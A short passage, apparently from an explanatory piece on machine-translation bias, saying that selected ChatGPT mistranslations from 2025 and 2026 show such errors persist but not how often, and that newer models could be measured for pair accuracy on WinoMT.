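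ChatGPT's mistranslations from September 2025 and July 2026 show that commercial systems still made such errors, but a few selected examples can't show how often they occur. Anyone with access to a newer model could measure its pair accuracy on the WinoMT pairs.
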